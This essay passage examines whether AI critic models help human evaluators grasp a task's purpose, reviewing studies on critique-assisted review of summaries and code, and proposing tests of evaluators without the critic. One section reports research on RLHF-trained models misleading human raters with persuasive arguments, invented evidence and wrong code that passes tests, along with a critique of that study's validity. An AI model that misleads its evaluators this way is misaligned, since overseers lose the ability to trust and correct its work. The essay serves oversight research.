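Comparing reasons this way would show how well the deputy understands the purpose on one day. That understanding might change after six months of judging summaries with a critic's comments beside each one. The critic might supply what the deputy doesn't know, or teach the deputy to look for it. It might also point out so much that the deputy stops thinking about the board.

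These effects would look the same while the deputy was using the critic, because in each case the deputy would catch more useless summaries than before. They would look different only after the manager took the critic away, as in these invented figures for the share of useless summaries that the deputy catches:

| Effect on the deputy's understanding | Before | With the critic | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
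| None, the critic only makes up for gaps | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| The critic improves it | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| The critic weakens it | 60% | 80% | 45% |

Two OpenAI experiments, published in 2022 and 2024, compared people with a critic to people without one, so they give some idea of the first two columns but not of the third.

### Finding flaws in summaries

In the earlier experiment, Saunders and colleagues gave contractors a passage of up to about 3,000 words, a question about it and a short summary that answered the question. The contractors had to write as many criticisms of the summary as they could, with no time limit. Some also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, sorted by the model's predictions of how helpful they would be, and could copy any of them with a click. The summaries came from the same model, from people who tried to answer well, or from people who deliberately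 included a flaw that was hard to spot.

Contractors who had the critic wrote about 50% more criticisms than those working alone. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries rather than 54%, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. They also found the deliberate flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27%.

The people who had planted the flaws then judged whether the other criticisms of their summaries were valid. They accepted 71% of those written with the critic's help and 73% of those written without it. Because the contractors with the critic wrote more criticisms, they also wrote more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

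The experiment gives little evidence about what the contractors understood. They edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they took from the model, so they were mostly choosing from a list. The model had learned to write criticisms from people in the same contractor pool, and Saunders and colleagues say it made the contractors more careful. Being careful helps an evaluator who already knows what matters, but the hired rater's problem wasn't carelessness.

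None of the flaws concerned why a requester wanted the summary. The contractors sorted them into missing information, wrong information, poor writing and a catch-all category. The largest increase was in criticisms about missing information. The contractors judged what was missing against the written question, so they could have counted the omitted supplier only if the question had asked about suppliers.

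### Finding bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a stronger critic on harder material. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. So that they would know what the bugs were, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into the code and describe each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed code. They could run the programs and typically spent about 50 minutes on each. Some started with an empty form, and others with one that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

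CriticGPT alone caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working without it. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred reviews written with CriticGPT to those written without it in 60% of comparisons. The assisted reviews were more comprehensive than those by contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.

The contractors helped mainly by deleting comments. The reviews they wrote with CriticGPT's help contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own reviews, though more than the reviews contractors wrote alone. Deciding which comments to ignore is part of understanding a task, so this is evidence that people still add something when a critic is better than they are at finding faults. The evidence is modest because other contractors, who had not asked for the code, decided what counted as a nitpick.

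One of the paper's sample reviews points out a plain error and also makes a comment that depends on the task's purpose. The request was for a function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside a folder called "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that ChatGPT's code only checked whether the path began with those characters, so it would also have opened a file in a folder called "/safedir2". The request had ruled out such access, so anyone could see that this comment mattered.

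CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading and so ignored possible uses that involve writing. The request didn't say whether the function's users would need to change the files. If they only need to display the files, read-only access is safer and the comment is wrong for this task. If they need to edit them, the function is useless without write access. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other comments on this code, but the severity of this one depends on facts that only the requester has.

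They chose code partly because people can judge more objectively whether a problem in it is real and important. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also means their main results come from a field where an evaluator can often judge an output without knowing what the task was for.

In a smaller test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to. Some contractors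 may also have been persuaded by complaints that the person who wrote the request would not have cared about, but the test could not detect this.

The critics also failed to help with one difficult task. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct, without running either. Showing them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the critic could not find the bugs, because they had sampled a great many solutions to get pairs that were hard to tell apart, but had spent much less computing power on the critiques.

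### Why longer critiques help some evaluators and not others

McAleese and colleagues found that a critic that makes more comments is more likely to catch a given bug, and also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented bug. They therefore added a setting for the length of a critique. The system generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + m × number of passages criticised

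where the predicted rating comes from a model of the contractors' preferences. Raising m produces longer critiques, which miss less and contain more that is false or trivial. The researchers did not know which value would be best for the people reading the critiques.

The answer probably depends on how well those people understand the task. Suppose that a short critique of the supplier summary makes two comments and mentions the missing supplier half the time. A long one makes five comments and mentions it 70% of the time. The other comments are true but don't matter, and the summary has room for only one correction. The manager recognises the important comment whenever it appears, while the hired rater picks a comment at random:

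| Critique | Manager corrects the right fault | Hired rater corrects the right fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two comments | 50% | 0.5 × 1/2 = 25% |
| Five comments | 70% | 0.7 × 1/5 = 14% |

The longer critique catches more of the important faults, which is the usual measure of a good critique, but it helps the manager and harms the rater. A rater with some idea of the purpose would do better than chance, and a critic that knew the purpose could help by ranking its comments.

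### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An evaluator can correctly reject the supplier summary after reading a comment about dates without learning why that verdict was right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on helping people judge difficult AI work measures whether the judge reached the correct verdict, with much less attention to whether a judge who rejects a flawed answer has identified the actual flaw. They argue that if the judge has not, there is less reason to expect them to do well on new cases.

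Both OpenAI experiments recorded whether people found a particular planted flaw. Recchia and colleagues make it possible to measure whether people find known errors in harder material. They collected long answers to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language, and had experts mark the errors. On some tasks the experts did better than the best models tested, so researchers can still check a critic against people who outperform it.

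The datasets tested models rather than human evaluators, and the marked errors are in reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion. A comparable dataset for testing whether evaluators understand a task's purpose would contain accurate outputs that a requester had rejected, each with the requester's reason. It could include the supplier summary, with the note "doesn't name the supplier the board is discussing". Researchers could then check whether an evaluator who rejects the summary gives the same reason.

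### Outputs that are good at winning approval

People can also misjudge an output because it is persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people would rate highly. They gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, which the freelancers could consult. They gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each program, and the students could run tests.

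The training made people approve of the outputs more often but barely made the outputs more correct. These are the shares of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

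After training, wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the original paper's code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit, and may explain a large part of the results. They tried to replicate only one setting, and when they corrected that experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, they say they do not dispute the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

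The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does. The bugs probably affected the figures from before the training less, and those figures are already high. Readers in a hurry accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers about a passage they had in front of them. But Wen and colleagues measured only whether people recognised correct answers, and their evaluators had no critic. A made-up statistic could just as easily have fooled someone who knew exactly what an answer was for.

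The incentive matters for critics because developers train them on approval too. CriticGPT learned from contractors' rankings of its critiques, so it could in principle have learned to sound perceptive. McAleese and colleagues had some protection against this because, in most of the training cases, the contractors knew about an inserted bug and could see whether a critique mentioned it. A developer training a critic to comment on what a task was for would need a similar check, such as requesters' own reasons for rejecting outputs. Without one, the people rating the critiques would tend to reward comments that sounded relevant.

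### What evaluators reward when they are unsure

*Plausibility as Failure* bears more directly on purpose than the experiments on code and summaries, because several of its questions describe somebody's situation. Three researchers assessed answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. In one question, a traveller who could only go in mid-May wanted help planning a spring trip to Japan to see the cherry blossoms. Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, recommended three cherry blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms have usually gone by mid-May.

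The festivals are reasonable suggestions for a trip to Japan, but they are useless to this traveller. The evaluators rarely objected to such irrelevant material. They favoured answers with many references, treated extra detail as a benefit, and gave longer answers better scores. They also confused the criteria, for example by giving an answer a low score for correctness because they found it too short.

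In the last round, the questions contained false assumptions. One asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Google's Gemini correctly said so, then listed changes anyway. The evaluators were members of the research team and knew what the study was about, but none of them reported the contradiction.

Three evaluators are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and the study had no comparison group. It also had no critic, so it cannot show whether one would have helped. A comment such as "these festivals are over by mid-May" might have been enough. But a critique is also fluent text, and evaluators who judge answers by their length might judge critiques the same way. They might trust eight comments on layout and missing dates more than one remark about the supplier.

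The evaluators' disagreements suggest that they had no shared idea of what the answers were for. One question gave the time of a meeting and asked which connection would get the traveller there. One of the three evaluators gave an answer the lowest score for relevance because it contained no timetable. Another noticed the same omission and gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest score without comment. A traveller who had to catch the train would probably have agreed with the first evaluator.

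### Comments that arrive before the evaluator has thought

The order of work may affect how much evaluators think for themselves. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors who had a critic started with its comments already on the form. They often left these comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Filling in the form beforehand is a sensible way to get thorough reviews quickly, but reviewers may read the critic's answer before asking themselves what is wrong with the program.

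The analysts in *Plausibility as Failure* assessed every answer themselves before reading what the evaluators had written, because people who already know a result tend to think it was obvious. A deputy could likewise write a verdict and a reason before opening the critic's comments. This takes a few more minutes per summary, but the manager would then have a record of what the deputy notices unaided, and could see whether the deputy's unaided judgment was getting better or worse.

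A similar problem arises when a model writes the purpose. In Peng's survey, most users called a model's draft of their purpose accurate, but they had no earlier statement of their own to compare it with. A manager who reads "The purpose is to identify the most common types of failure" may accept it because it sounds reasonable. If the manager had first written a sentence alone, it would probably have mentioned the supplier.

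Critics may also improve an evaluator's understanding. A comment that the summary names no suppliers could remind a deputy of the board meeting, and after a few such comments the deputy might look for supplier names without help. But an evaluator can learn from a critic only what the critic puts into words. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could identify some summaries as poor without being able to point out the fault, and this gap did not clearly shrink as the models got larger.

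OpenAI did not retest the contractors without the critic in either experiment, so neither shows whether they had gained or lost skill. McAleese and colleagues note that few long-term studies follow people who work with such tools, and suggest tracking their productivity. But productivity would not show whether people's skill had changed, because a deputy who had forgotten what the summaries were for could still process them quickly.

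None of the studies in this section measured whether the evaluators understood the purpose of the work. They show that critics help people find many faults that anyone could confirm by checking the work against a written request, and that people accept much that only looks right. They didn't test whether a critic makes up for a weak grasp of the task, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

### Testing an evaluator without the critic

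A manager or researcher could directly measure how well an evaluator understands the task by taking the critic away for an hour and giving the evaluator a few exercises.

In the simplest exercise, the deputy states the purpose back to the manager in two or three sentences, covering the decision, who will make it and anything that would make the summary useless to them. The manager marks what is wrong or missing. But the deputy can repeat the manager's words without being able to use them. The company commanders in Shattuck's study explained their plans to their battalion commander before anything went wrong, and about half of their later decisions still did not match what he wanted. Asking the deputy for an example also helps, such as a summary that would follow the request and still be no use to the board.

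The deputy can also predict which of two summaries the manager will reject. The manager decides first, in private, and both write down their reasons. Guessing is right half the time, so the exercise needs a fair number of pairs. With 20, a deputy who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. The manager should judge a few pairs twice, because the deputy can hardly be expected to match the manager's judgments more often than the manager repeats them.

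A third exercise uses planted summaries that pass every written check but don't serve the purpose. The manager, or somebody else who knows the purpose, writes ten of these and mixes them with ten good ones. A critic should first check all 20 against the written criteria, because a deputy could reject a 700-word summary for its length without understanding the purpose. The score is the share of planted summaries rejected minus the share of good ones rejected. A deputy who rejects eight planted summaries and two good ones scores 80% − 20% = 60%, and one who rejects everything scores zero.

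Finally, the deputy can go through a list of true criticisms and cross out those that do not matter. For the supplier summary, the list might include the missing dates, the missing sites, a clumsy sentence and the missing supplier. The important criticism should sometimes be the shortest and most hesitantly worded, since evaluators may otherwise pick it out by its tone.

Researchers have tried parts of these exercises, mostly with correctness in place of purpose:

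| Exercise | Closest trial | Did the right answer depend on a requester's purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose back | Shattuck's officers explained their plans to their commander | Yes, but the study scored their later decisions |
| Predict the requester's choice | Shattuck's officers responded to surprises; McAleese and colleagues had contractors choose between two programs | Yes for the officers; no for the programs, which a test suite had judged |
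| Spot planted outputs | Saunders and colleagues planted flaws in summaries; McAleese and colleagues planted bugs | No |
| Dismiss true but irrelevant criticisms | McAleese and colleagues had contractors look for nitpicks | No, other contractors decided what was a nitpick |

The last exercise may be the hardest to score. The contractors agreed well on whether a critique mentioned a particular inserted bug, but less well on whether it contained nitpicks. They might have agreed more about nitpicks if a requester had told them what the program was for. In that case, the exercise would measure understanding of the purpose. Otherwise, much of what people call a nitpick would be a matter of taste.

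To find out how critics affect this understanding, researchers would have to give evaluators the exercises before they start using a critic and again some months later, with new outputs each time. They would also need a group that works without a critic, because evaluators learn from practice and the requester's purpose may change in the meantime. A third group could write down its own verdicts before seeing the critic's comments. If that group's scores held steady and those of the group that saw the comments first fell, the order of work would be the cause, and a manager could change the order and keep the critic.
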